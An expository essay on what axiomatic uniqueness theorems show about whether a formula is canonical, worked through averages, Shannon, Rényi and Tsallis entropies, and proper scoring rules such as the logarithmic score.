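# Axiomatic uniqueness theorems as evidence that a formalism is canonical

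## What a uniqueness theorem proves and what it can support

A uniqueness theorem, or characterization theorem, proves that exactly one formula satisfies a given list of axioms, up to a stated freedom such as the choice of units. Well-known examples concern Shannon entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution; the laws of probability; expected utility, a rule for choosing between gambles; and the Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Defenders of these formulas often cite the theorems as evidence that the formula is canonical, meaning that the concept requires that formula rather than allowing several equally good ones. A similar step occurs in the argument that any sufficiently capable artificial agent must behave like an expected utility maximizer.

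How much support a theorem gives depends on its parts, and an example small enough to work by hand has all of them.

### Averaging two numbers

The numbers 2 and 8 have an arithmetic mean of 5, a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 4, and a harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals) of 3.2. What requirements would rule out all but one of these means?

The candidate class is the set of formulas under consideration before any axiom applies. Here it contains every function F that takes two positive numbers and returns a positive number, even useless ones like the function that always returns 7. It excludes answers that are ranges and answers that depend on a third quantity, such as how reliable each measurement was.

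We now add three axioms. Reflexivity means that the average of a number with itself is that number, so F(x, x) = x. Symmetry means that the order of the inputs makes no difference. Strict increase means that raising either input raises the result. Reflexivity and strict increase alone imply that the average of two different numbers lies strictly between them, because for x < y we have x = F(x, x) < F(x, y) < F(y, y) = y.

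Bisymmetry is less familiar. Write four numbers in a two-by-two square. Average each row and then average the two results, or start with the columns instead. Bisymmetry requires the same final number either way:

F(F(x, y), F(u, v)) = F(F(x, u), F(y, v))

In 1948 the mathematician János Aczél proved that these four axioms, together with continuity (a small enough change in the inputs makes only a small change in the result), leave exactly the quasi-arithmetic means:

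F(x, y) = φ⁻¹( (φ(x) + φ(y)) / 2 )

Here φ is a continuous, strictly increasing function. The formula converts both numbers to another scale, takes the ordinary midpoint there, and converts back. *Means and covariance functions for geostatistical compositional data* (2015) lists the familiar cases: φ(x) = x gives the arithmetic mean, the logarithm gives the geometric mean, the reciprocal (with a minus sign to make φ increasing) gives the harmonic mean, and other powers of x give the power means.

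That family is still infinite, but two requirements about the scale of measurement narrow it further. If the answer should not depend on the choice between metres and feet, then multiplying both inputs by a constant must multiply the result by the same constant. *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014) shows that the only quasi-arithmetic means with this property are the power means, including the geometric mean. If the zero point is also a convention, as on the Celsius scale, then adding a constant to both inputs must add it to the result. The geometric mean does not meet this requirement, since it is 4 for 2 and 8 but about 5.2, rather than 5, for 3 and 9. Together, the two requirements leave only the arithmetic mean. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) includes this result in a survey of such theorems.

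The axioms narrow the answer very unevenly. Before the zero-point axiom is added, every number strictly between 2 and 8 is still possible, since some power mean equals it.

### What each part of the theorem does

Reflexivity, symmetry, bisymmetry and the two scale requirements are substantive axioms, since each is a claim about what averaging is. Continuity is a regularity axiom, a condition that rules out irregular solutions and is often presented as technical. The function φ in Aczél's theorem is unique only up to a change of unit and zero point, so aφ + b gives the same averages as φ whenever a is positive.

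Aczél's proof uses continuity to rule out gaps in a scale built by repeated averaging. The proof assigns 0 to a number a and 1 to a number b, then ½ to their average, ¼ to the average of a and that midpoint, and so on, until every fraction between 0 and 1 whose denominator is a power of two has a place on the scale. Bisymmetry guarantees that different ways of reaching the same fraction give the same number. Without continuity, the numbers reached this way might leave a gap somewhere between a and b, and the scale would not measure the numbers inside it.

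No such gap can exist, even without assuming continuity. Burai, Kiss and Szokol (2021), in *Characterization of quasi-arithmetic means without regularity condition*, supposed there was a gap from X to Y and averaged each end with a third number α, giving an interval from F(α, X) to F(α, Y). They found uncountably many choices of α whose intervals do not overlap. This is impossible, because each interval would contain a different rational number and the rationals are countable. Continuity was therefore unnecessary in Aczél's list, though proving this took more than seventy years. *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity* (2026) extends the result to averages of more than two numbers.

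An axiom is independent of the others on its list if it does not follow from them. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Independence of an axiom system*, the classical way to prove independence is to produce a case in which that axiom is false and all the others are true. Such cases are easy to find for all but one of the axioms on Aczél's list.

| Axiom removed | A formula that satisfies the rest |
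| --- | --- |
| Reflexivity | x + y |
| Symmetry | (x + 2y) / 3 |
| Strict increase | the larger of x and y |
| Bisymmetry | (x + √(xy) + y) / 3 |
| Continuity | none exists |

The Heronian mean, the formula in the bisymmetry row, fails bisymmetry on the square with rows (1, 4) and (16, 16). Averaging the rows first gives 8.148, while averaging the columns first gives 8.139. The formula still looks like a good average, and few people would have rejected it on sight for this reason, which suggests that bisymmetry excludes more than its wording makes obvious.

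A redundant axiom does no logical harm. Schlimm (2013), in *Axioms in mathematical practice*, argues that having as few axioms as possible is an ideal, not a requirement. But redundancy matters when judging evidence, because a critic who rejects continuity might wrongly think that the theorem's conclusion no longer follows. Whether a regularity axiom is merely technical has to be checked for each list of axioms, since an axiom that is redundant in one list can be essential in another. Kiss and Okamura (2026), in *On regularity-free characterization of bisymmetric means*, proved that continuity still follows when symmetry is dropped, and that the solutions are then weighted means, with weights p and 1 − p in place of ½ and ½. Continuity no longer follows when reflexivity is dropped, because for any two positive weights that do not add up to 1, a discontinuous solution exists on some interval.

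The standard guide to this kind of work, the economist William Thomson's *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (2001), treats conceptual independence alongside logical independence. Requirements can be logically independent but not conceptually independent, as the scale requirements are. The geometric mean satisfies the unit requirement and violates the zero-point requirement, so the two are logically independent. Yet both express the idea that conventions of measurement should not affect the answer, so someone who treats them as separate reasons for the arithmetic mean is counting one reason twice.

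### Many formulas, one or none

Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, suggest treating an axiom as the set of all rules that satisfy it. A list of axioms then corresponds to the overlap of these sets, which may contain many rules, exactly one, or none. The result is a uniqueness theorem if the overlap contains exactly one rule and an impossibility theorem if it contains none.

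Small changes to a list of axioms can change the outcome. If bisymmetry is replaced by the similar condition of associativity, F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)), no average satisfies the list. Burai and colleagues prove this in two lines. For a < b, associativity and reflexivity give F(a, F(a, b)) = F(F(a, a), b) = F(a, b). But F(a, b) is smaller than b, so strict increase requires F(a, F(a, b)) to be smaller than F(a, b), a contradiction.

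Whether a set of axioms identifies a unique mechanism can also depend on the size of the problem. Random serial dictatorship hands out indivisible objects, such as dormitory rooms, by drawing a random order of people and letting each in turn take their favorite remaining object. It satisfies three axioms: no assignment it produces could be improved for one person without hurting another, people with identical rankings get identical chances, and nobody gains by lying about their ranking. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, determined when it is the only mechanism that satisfies all three. With two or three people, it is the only one for any number of objects. With four people, it is the only one if there are exactly four objects but not otherwise, and with five or more people, there are always others. Strengthening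 the axioms does not reliably restore uniqueness. If the fairness axiom is strengthened to envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers another person's chances, no mechanism satisfies all three.

Someone who had seen only the 2001 proof for three people and three objects could easily have concluded that the axioms force this mechanism in general. Thomson (2023) argues in *Characterizations and Impossibilities* that the main goal of axiomatic work is not such a characterization but learning what axioms imply in various combinations and where they conflict.

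### Representation theorems

A representation theorem proves that any preference or ordering obeying certain axioms can be described by a numerical function of a certain form. Suppose a person can compare any two of five holiday destinations and never ranks them in a circle. Then each destination can be given a number so that preferred destinations always have higher numbers. From most to least preferred, the numbers could be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 or 100, 9, 8, 2, 0.

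Unlike a uniqueness theorem, a representation theorem leaves open which ranking to adopt, since every consistent ranking satisfies the axioms and has its own numerical representation. Many representation theorems add a uniqueness clause, for example that the function is fixed up to unit and zero point, but that clause concerns the numerical description of a given preference, not which preference to have. Aczél's theorem is similar. It shows that every F satisfying the axioms corresponds to some φ, but does not determine which one. The scale requirements were needed to narrow the result to one formula.

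### From proof to canonical status

A uniqueness theorem proves only that the formula follows from the axioms. People who cite one often confuse this with the claims that the axioms are true of the concept and that the formula is canonical.

Suppose someone walks one kilometre at 2 km/h and the next at 8 km/h. The walk takes 30 minutes plus 7.5 minutes, so the average speed is 3.2 km/h, the harmonic mean. The theorem that singles out the arithmetic mean is still correct, but its zero-point axiom is false for speeds averaged over equal distances. In social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, the corresponding question is whether an axiom is desirable. Endriss and Schmidtlein note that an axiom in this field is a property someone has argued for on normative grounds.

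Even when the axioms fit, a formalism is canonical only if the candidate class includes every serious rival and the axioms come from the concept itself rather than from one particular use of it. The meaning of "average", for example, does not determine whether zero is a convention. Leinster (2020) makes the same point in *Entropy and Diversity* about measures of information and of biological diversity, writing that what counts as a desirable property "depends on one's perspective".

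There is also a more basic puzzle about how a uniqueness theorem can support a formula at all, since within the candidate class, a list of axioms that leaves exactly one formula is logically equivalent to that formula. The economist Philippe Mongin, whom Endriss and Schmidtlein discuss, saw this equivalence and concluded that a characterization is interesting because of the principles one can attach to the axioms and cannot easily read off the formula. I think that is right, but it means that confidence in the formula can be no higher than confidence in the whole list. Someone who is 90% sure of each of five axioms, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only 59% sure of all five.

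### Four questions to ask of each theorem

Marichal warns that a characterization can be worthless if its conditions are purely technical, with no clear interpretation, or if they already contain the result. For example, an axiom requiring the average to be equally far from both inputs would immediately single out the arithmetic mean, but would be no more convincing than the formula itself. Four questions help to distinguish such characterizations from better ones.

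1. What is the candidate class? A rival outside it has lost before any axiom applies.
2. Which axioms carry the result, and what appears when each is weakened? If a whole family of sensible formulas appears, the axiom was making a real choice and needs a real defence.
3. Does anyone have reasons to believe those axioms other than the formula itself? In an interview with Chun and Chambers (2021), in *William Thomson*, Thomson called axioms "the reasons, written in mathematical form", while accepting that researchers sometimes need less compelling ones as temporary crutches.
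4. Does an operational result pick the same formula? An operational result is a theorem that finds the formula as the answer to a practical problem, without using the axioms.

On the last question, the case for the arithmetic mean is weak, because different practical problems call for different averages. Marichal describes a definition by Oscar Chisini, under which the mean is the number that can replace every input without changing some chosen total. If the total is a sum, the mean is arithmetic. If it is a product, as with growth rates that compound, the mean is geometric, and if it is a sum of reciprocals, as with the walker's travel time, the mean is harmonic. The arithmetic mean is therefore canonical at most for some of these problems. Shannon entropy has a stronger case, because the problem of finding the shortest possible code for a message leads to the same formula as the axioms.

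## Shannon entropy and the alternatives that appear when its axioms are relaxed

In 1948 the mathematician and engineer Claude Shannon looked for a number that would measure how uncertain someone is about an outcome when that person knows only the probabilities. Shannon's answer, for probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, was the entropy

H(p₁, …, pₙ) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The surprisal of an outcome with probability p is −log p, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An outcome of probability ½ has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one of probability ¼ has a surprisal of 2 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

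The candidate class contains every function that assigns a number to each finite list of probabilities. This already excludes some serious measures. Ecologists use entropy to measure a community's diversity, treating each species' share of the population as its probability. Leinster argues that diversity also depends on how similar the species are, which no function in the candidate class can take into account.

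### Four sets of axioms

Shannon assumed three things.

1. Continuity: H varies continuously with the probabilities.
2. Monotonicity: when all outcomes are equally likely, H increases with their number.
3. The chain rule: the entropy of a two-stage choice equals the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second.

Shannon's own example of the chain rule has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A two-stage procedure gives the same probabilities: toss a fair coin, stop on heads, and on tails choose between the other two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The second stage happens only half the time, so its entropy has a weight of ½:

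H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

In bits, this is 1.459 = 1 + ½ × 0.918.

Aleksandr Khinchin published a second list of axioms in 1953. He kept continuity and the chain rule but replaced monotonicity with two other conditions. Expansibility means that adding an impossible outcome leaves H unchanged. Maximality means that, for a given number of outcomes, H is largest when they are equally likely. Together they imply a slightly weaker form of monotonicity, in which the entropy of equally likely outcomes never decreases as their number grows. For example, six equally likely outcomes have the same entropy when an impossible seventh is added, and that entropy cannot exceed the entropy of seven equally likely outcomes. Furuichi's *A generalized Faddeev's axiom and the uniqueness theorem for Tsallis entropy* gives a more general list that includes Khinchin's as a special case.

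In 1956, D. A. Faddeev characterized entropy without assuming monotonicity or maximality. His axioms were that the order of the outcomes does not matter, that H is continuous for two outcomes, and that the chain rule holds whenever an outcome splits in two. Csiszár (2008), in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*, describes how later work weakened the continuity axiom further, until G. Diderrich needed only that the entropy of two outcomes stays within fixed bounds. Requiring that entropy to be non-negative is not enough. Since 1948, this line of work has made the regularity axiom much weaker but kept the chain rule.

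The chain rule is less visible in Baez, Fritz and Leinster (2011), in *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss*, who consider processes instead of single distributions. Suppose someone rolls a fair die and records only whether the result is odd or even. The entropy falls from 2.585 bits to 1 bit, so the process loses 1.585 bits. Three axioms determine this measure of loss up to the choice of units:

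- The losses of successive processes add up.
- If a coin with probability λ of heads decides which of two processes to run, the total loss is λ times the loss of one plus 1 − λ times the loss of the other.
- The loss varies continuously with the process.

The expression −p log p is not apparent in any of these axioms. The proof reaches it by defining the entropy of a distribution as the information lost by merging all its outcomes into one, deriving the chain rule from the first two axioms, and then applying Faddeev's theorem. Someone who doubts the chain rule should therefore also doubt one of those two axioms, most naturally the second, which includes the same weighting by probability.

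### From the chain rule to the logarithm

Write L(n) for the entropy of n equally likely outcomes. Choosing one of mn equally likely outcomes is the same as choosing one of m equal groups and then one of its n members. The second stage has entropy L(n) whichever group comes up, so the chain rule gives

L(mn) = L(m) + L(n)

Logarithms satisfy this equation, but so does the number of prime factors of n, which is why the proof needs a regularity axiom. Shannon used monotonicity to compare powers. For example, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lies between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Since L(3¹⁰) = 10 L(3), L(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times L(2). Using 3¹⁰⁰ narrows the range to 1.58–1.59, and higher powers narrow it toward log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585. The same argument works for every n, so L(n) = K log n, where the constant K sets the unit.

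The chain rule then extends the result to fractions. To get probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, roll a fair die and call faces 1 to 3 outcome A, faces 4 and 5 outcome B, and face 6 outcome C. Learning the face amounts to learning the letter and then the face within that letter:

L(6) = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ L(3) + ⅓ L(2) + ⅙ L(1)

Every term except the one we want is a logarithm, and solving for it gives 1.459 bits again. The method works for any probabilities that are fractions, since they have a common denominator. Continuity extends the result to all other lists of probabilities, because we can approximate them as closely as we like with lists of fractions.

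A computer has checked this argument using the proof-checking language Lean. The package, Reservoir's *Shannon Entropy Characterization in Lean*, follows Shannon's three steps for finite sets of outcomes, and Anthropic's model Claude contributed substantially to it. Its axioms include one that Shannon left implicit, that relabelling the outcomes does not change the entropy. For ordered lists of probabilities, Furuichi derives this from continuity and the chain rule. The check cannot show that the axioms are true of uncertainty, and a computer could equally well check Furuichi's main theorem, which singles out a different entropy.

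### A different weight for the second stage

Furuichi's theorem changes only one part of Faddeev's list. If the first stage leads to the second with probability p, the second stage's entropy has a weight of p^q instead of p, where q is a fixed number. For q other than 1, the only solutions are positive multiples of the Tsallis entropy

S_q = (1 − Σ pᵢ^q) / (q − 1)

which approaches Shannon entropy (with natural logarithms) as q approaches 1. J. Havrda and F. Charvát had introduced this entropy in information theory in 1967, and the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed it for statistical mechanics in 1988. Baez and colleagues obtain the same family by changing the weight in their second axiom in the same way.

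For q = 2, the entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and Shannon's example becomes

S₂(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = S₂(1/2, 1/2) + ¼ S₂(2/3, 1/3)

or 0.611 = 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.444.

The second stage has a weight of ¼ in S₂ because S₂ is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution will differ. The draws can differ at the first stage, which has probability ½, or they can both reach the second stage, which has probability ¼, and differ there. The weight p, here ½, is right for a quantity that is added each time the second stage happens, such as the number of binary digits needed to report its result.

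Tsallis entropy is not additive, meaning that the entropy of two independent draws is not the sum of their separate entropies. Each fair coin has S₂ = 0.5, but two fair coins have S₂ = 0.75. In general,

S_q(A, B) = S_q(A) + S_q(B) + (1 − q) S_q(A) S_q(B)

The new weight also makes the regularity axiom unnecessary. Csiszár calls this remarkable, but the argument for equally likely outcomes is short. With weights p^q, splitting mn outcomes into m groups of n gives L(mn) = L(m) + m^(1−q) L(n). Splitting them into n groups of m gives L(mn) = L(n) + n^(1−q) L(m). Equating the two shows that L(n) must be proportional to 1 − n^(1−q). When q = 1, the two equations are the same and don't determine L, so only Shannon's case needs continuity or monotonicity.

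### A different average

Alfréd Rényi kept additivity but changed how the surprisals are averaged. In Shannon's example, the surprisals are 1, 1.585 and 2.585 bits, and Shannon entropy is their arithmetic mean, weighted by probability. Rényi allowed any quasi-arithmetic mean, which transforms the values, averages them and then reverses the transformation.

Additivity then does the job that the zero-point requirement did for ordinary averages. Adding an independent fair coin toss raises every surprisal by 1 bit, so it must raise the average by 1 bit. Apart from the arithmetic mean, only means based on an exponential scale have this property, and they give the Rényi entropies:

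H_α = (1 / (1 − α)) log Σ pᵢ^α

The number α is the order. Rényi conjectured that no other quasi-arithmetic means give additive entropies, and Zoltán Daróczy proved it.

At order 2, the exponential scale turns each surprisal back into a probability. The average of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, each weighted by itself, is 14/36, and converting that average to a surprisal gives −log₂(14/36) = 1.363 bits. The chain rule fails because it would require 1.424 bits.

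As α approaches 0, the formula gives the Hartley entropy, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. As α grows without limit, it gives the min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely outcome. The example has a Hartley entropy of 1.585 bits and a min-entropy of 1 bit.

| Entropy | Value for (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | Chain rule | Additive | Subadditive | Continuous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
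| Shannon | 1.459 bits | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Hartley | 1.585 bits | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.363 bits | no | yes | no | yes |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.611 | only with weight p² | no | yes | yes |

Ecologists use the whole Rényi family. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of species, called a Hill number. For a community with shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the Hill number is 3 at order 0, 2.75 at order 1 (Shannon), 2.57 at order 2, and 2 in the limit of high orders. Lower orders give more weight to rare species. Leinster points out that there are eight species of great ape but 99.99% of great apes are human, so for some purposes there is effectively only one species. Leinster also proves that the Hill numbers are the only diversity measures with certain natural properties. Those axioms determine a family of formulas, and the choice among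 them depends on the purpose.

### Replacing the chain rule with subadditivity

Subadditivity means that the joint entropy of two variables, independent or not, is never more than the sum of their separate entropies. This is plausible, since learning about one variable might tell us something about the other, but combining them should not add uncertainty.

Rényi entropy of order 2 violates subadditivity, the requirement that the joint entropy of two variables never exceed the sum of their separate entropies. Suppose two alarms each ring on 20% of days but never on the same day. Each alarm has an order-2 entropy of 0.556 bits, and the two entropies sum to 1.113 bits. But the pair has three possible states, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and its order-2 entropy is 1.184 bits.

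János Aczél, B. Forte and C. T. Ng proved in 1974 that the only measures satisfying symmetry, expansibility, additivity and subadditivity are the combinations aH + bH₀, where H is Shannon entropy, H₀ is Hartley entropy, and a and b are nonnegative. Csiszár considers this the most intuitively appealing of the axiomatic results. It is also better evidence for Shannon entropy than Shannon's original theorem, because none of its axioms specifies how to weight the entropy of the second stage of a choice.

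Requiring continuity for two outcomes removes the Hartley term. A coin that lands tails once in a million tosses has a Hartley entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin, but its entropy drops to 0 if tails becomes impossible. The continuity requirement is therefore substantive, because it excludes a measure that is right for some purposes, such as counting how many different messages a system must be able to store.

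The mixtures also follow from a coding problem. *Lossless Source Coding with Marginal Distribution Constraint* (Li, Chen and Asoodeh, 2026) considers encoding data so that every symbol of the code has a prescribed distribution Q, for example to make memory cells wear evenly. If the data are independent draws from a distribution P, the number of code symbols needed per draw approaches the larger of H(P)/H(Q) and H₀(P)/H₀(Q).

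Suppose a measure is additive, never increases when one variable is computed from another, and for several identically distributed variables is at most the sum of their separate values. If m code symbols are enough to recover n draws, then n times the measure of P is at most m times the measure of Q. Li and colleagues choose comparison distributions that bound the measure from above and below, and the bounds meet at a mixture of Shannon and Hartley entropy. The argument needs only this weak form of subadditivity, for identically distributed variables. The practical counterpart of continuity in the coding problem is to let the decoder fail with a probability that shrinks to zero. The Hartley ratio then disappears, and the answer is H(P)/H(Q).

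Without subadditivity or the chain rule, far more measures satisfy the axioms. In *A complete characterisation of conditional entropies*, Rubboli, Haapasalo and Tomamichel (2026) assume that entropy is additive and has a fixed unit, that relabelling outcomes or adding impossible ones doesn't change it, and that mixing a distribution to make it more even never lowers it. The measures that satisfy these axioms are exactly the weighted averages of Rényi entropies of different orders. The proof uses the fact that if every Rényi entropy of P is lower than that of Q, then mixing can turn enough independent copies of P into the same number of copies of Q. Any measure that satisfies the axioms therefore cannot be higher for P than for Q.

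Their main result is about conditional entropy, the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Shannon's version takes the entropy of X for each value of Y and averages the results by probability. Rubboli and colleagues object that the classical theorems prescribe such an averaging rule instead of deriving it. In its place they require that processing Y, for example by adding noise, never reduces the uncertainty about X. The basic solutions have the form

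(1/t) log Σ P(y) exp(t · R(y))

where R(y) is an average of Rényi entropies of X for that value of Y, and t controls how much the more uncertain cases count. Only some combinations of t and the averaging weights satisfy all the axioms. Those that do, with their limits and weighted averages, make up all the solutions. As t approaches 0 the formula becomes Shannon's kind of average, but the axioms do not require this.

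### The shortest code

Shannon wrote that the uniqueness theorem and its assumptions were "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served mainly to make later definitions plausible. He held that the real justification for those definitions lay in their implications.

The most important of these implications is the source-coding theorem. Suppose we want to record a series of outcomes, each of which is A, B or C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We could write 0 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C, which takes 1.5 binary digits per outcome on average. Encoding outcomes in pairs, with the shortest codewords for the most common pairs, reduces the average to 1.486. Shannon proved that longer blocks can bring the average as close as we like to the entropy, 1.459, and that no code that allows exact recovery can have a lower average than the entropy.

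In a long series of N outcomes, about half will be the first outcome, a third the second and a sixth the third. Any particular series with these proportions has a probability of about 2^(−NH), so there are about 2^(NH) of them, and numbering them takes about NH binary digits. This reasoning doesn't involve two-stage choices. The logarithm enters because n binary digits can distinguish 2ⁿ messages.

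This is much stronger support for Shannon entropy than the axioms alone, but it is support for a particular use. With a different practical problem, the answer can be a Rényi entropy:

- If the cost of a codeword grows exponentially with its length, the best achievable cost depends on a Rényi entropy whose order reflects how fast the cost grows.
- In cryptography, the chance of guessing a secret on the first try depends on the min-entropy. In the example it is ½, which corresponds to 1 bit.
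- Csiszár also lists uses in random search, in coding for noisy channels, and in privacy amplification, which distils a secure key from a partly exposed one.

In *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy*, Landsman (2026) also describes a use for Rényi's measures in hypothesis testing, and treats Shannon entropy as a special case of KL divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two probability distributions.

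Csiszár agrees with Shannon that a measure of information is justified by theorems about its use. But he credits the axiomatic approach with leading Havrda and Charvát to a new measure of practical interest, and Rényi to entropies that other people later found uses for. He also sees a benefit in proofs that no other measures have certain desirable properties.

### The dispute over Tsallis entropy in physics

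In statistical mechanics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a coarser description. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) derives Shannon's formula by counting these arrangements. For example, six particles can be divided among three states in the ratio 3:2:1 in 60 ways, and log₂ 60 is 5.91 bits, or 0.98 bits per particle. With 600 particles in the same ratio, the result is 1.44 bits per particle, and as the number of particles grows it approaches 1.459, the Shannon entropy of those proportions. The derivation assumes that each particle's state can vary independently. According to Korbel, correlations, constraints or a dependence on history can change the count, and the same method then gives other entropies.

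Tsallis entropy, S_q, is the best-known proposal for such systems. In *Senses along Which the Entropy Sq Is Unique*, Tsallis (2023) describes the claim that Shannon's form is the only one admissible in physics as "definitively wrong, and yet not rare". He cites theorems by R. J. V. dos Santos and Sumiyoshi Abe that derive S_q uniquely from modified versions of Shannon's and Khinchin's axioms. These theorems are as valid as the originals, but they take the parameter q as given, so they cannot establish which value of q describes a physical system, or that any value does.

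The physical argument for S_q is that thermodynamics needs an entropy that grows in proportion to the number of particles, N. If strong correlations allow only N² equally likely arrangements, Shannon entropy grows only like log N, while S_q with q = ½ equals 2(N − 1).

Tsallis also cites a result about computer models of fluids on a lattice. The result assumes that the entropy is a sum of separate terms, one for each probability. A D-dimensional model with a single particle mass and speed can then have both the same laws for all observers moving at constant velocity and an entropy that never decreases only if q = 1 − 2/D. This is good evidence for S_q in those models, since q is derived from the model rather than fitted to data.

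Evidence from observed distributions is weaker. Physicists predict a distribution by maximizing an entropy subject to constraints such as a known average energy, and maximizing S_q can produce the heavy tails seen in many complex systems. But maximizing the Rényi entropy of the same order gives the same distribution. Christian Beck and E. G. D. Cohen also showed that ordinary statistical mechanics produces such tails if the temperature fluctuates suitably. As Korbel emphasizes, different entropies, constraints or dynamics can lead to the same distribution, so observing it does not establish which entropy is correct.

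Another objection is that maximizing S_q can introduce correlations that the available information doesn't support. Suppose we know only that each of two alarms rings on 20% of days. Maximizing Shannon entropy treats them as independent, so that both ring on 4% of days. Maximizing S₂ implies that they never ring on the same day, although nothing we know suggests a connection. Whether a method of inference may introduce such correlations is the central question in a controversy over axioms for maximizing entropy that John Shore and Rodney Johnson proposed in 1980. The objection is strong against S_q as a general rule for reasoning from limited information, but weaker for systems whose parts are known to be strongly correlated, which are the ones Tsallis had in mind.

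## The logarithmic score, KL divergence and cross-entropy training

Surprisal, −log p, can also serve as a penalty for forecasts. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 70%, the penalty is −log 0.7 = 0.36 on a wet day and −log 0.3 = 1.20 on a dry one. (Logarithms in this section are natural, and the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) A scoring rule is any formula that grades stated probabilities against what happened. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proved that the logarithmic score is essentially the only scoring rule that is both strictly proper and local. Developers train language models with this score. The expected penalty for stating the wrong probabilities exceeds the minimum by exactly the KL divergence, so theorems about KL divergence are a second way to derive the same formula.

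### Strict propriety and locality

Let S(q, i) be the score for stating the probabilities q = (q₁, …, qₙ) when outcome i happens. Someone who believes p expects a score of Σ pᵢ S(q, i). The rule is strictly proper if, for every p, this expectation is highest only at q = p. The obvious score S(q, i) = qᵢ is not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes rain has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) for stating a probability q of rain, so they do best by stating 100%.

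The Brier score and the spherical score are both strictly proper. The Brier score is a penalty equal to (1 − q)² for the outcome that happened plus q² for each of the others. The spherical score is qᵢ divided by the square root of Σ qⱼ². *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) explains that there are so many proper scoring rules because every decision problem generates its own.

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Suppose two forecasters both gave that outcome 50%, but one put the remaining 50% on a single alternative and the other split it evenly between two. Their log scores are equal, but their Brier penalties are 0.5 and 0.375. Locality is plausible if probabilities for outcomes that did not occur should not count, but less plausible when near misses matter. With temperatures, for example, a forecast centered one degree off seems better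 than one centered fifteen degrees off, even if both gave the actual temperature the same probability.

Together with smoothness, the two properties lead to the logarithm in a few lines. Write the local score as sᵢ(qᵢ). At the best forecast, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another cannot change the expected score to first order, so pᵢ sᵢ′(qᵢ) must be the same for every outcome. Strict propriety puts the best forecast at q = p. With three outcomes, this means

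p₁ s₁′(p₁) = p₂ s₂′(p₂) = p₃ s₃′(p₃)

for all probabilities that add up to 1. Now hold p₁ fixed and move probability between outcomes 2 and 3. The first expression stays the same, so the second must too, even though p₂ has changed. Hence x s₂′(x) is a constant a, and the same constant works for the other outcomes. Integrating s′(x) = a/x gives

sᵢ(x) = a log x + bᵢ

with a positive. The numbers bᵢ do not depend on the forecast, so they give nobody a reason to change it.

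The argument requires at least three outcomes. With only two, fixing p₁ also fixes p₂, so no probability is left to vary. Locality also rules out no scores in this case, because q₁ determines q₂ and every score therefore depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. The Brier penalty, for example, becomes 2(1 − qᵢ)². The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the log score for yes-or-no questions.

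A weaker form of locality allows more scores. For a continuous quantity, the score can depend on the slope and curvature of the forecast density at the observed value as well as its height. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) reports that the proper scores of this kind are combinations of the log score and "key local" scores, the simplest of which comes from Aapo Hyvärinen. A statistician can compute key local scores without knowing the constant that makes the density add up to 1, which is often hard to calculate. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) constructs similar scores for discrete outcomes by letting each score also depend on the probabilities of neighboring outcomes.

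### Two forecasts in opposite order

Suppose the true probabilities of two outcomes are 0.9 and 0.1. One forecast is too cautious and the other is too confident.

| Forecast | Excess log loss (nats) | Excess Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.116 | 0.080 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.367 | 0.020 |

The excess is the expected penalty for stating q minus the expected penalty for stating the true distribution p. For the log score it is the KL divergence D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and for the Brier score it is the squared distance Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². Both are Bregman divergences, which measure the gap between a convex function and its tangent. According to *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026), a differentiable score is strictly proper exactly when its excess is a Bregman divergence.

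The scores give different results because they weight decisions differently. Suppose people can pay c to insure against a loss of 1, and do so whenever the forecast probability of the loss exceeds c. A wrong forecast costs them money only if c lies between the forecast and the true probability. Averaging this cost evenly over all values of c gives the Brier excess, up to a constant factor. Weighting each c by 1/(c(1 − c)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives the log excess. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to construct further proper scores. For the forecast of 0.999, insurance prices between 0.99 and 0.999 account for 61% of the excess log loss but only 17% of the Brier excess.

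The log weighting is clearly right for data compression, since a code designed for the probabilities q has an average length per outcome that is D(p‖q) greater than that of the best code. Log excesses also stay the same when an outcome is subdivided without changing the forecasts in substance, whereas Brier excesses can change. If the 10% outcome covers two equally likely cases, and both forecasts divide its probability evenly between them, the log excesses are still 0.116 and 0.367, but the Brier excesses fall to 0.060 and 0.015.

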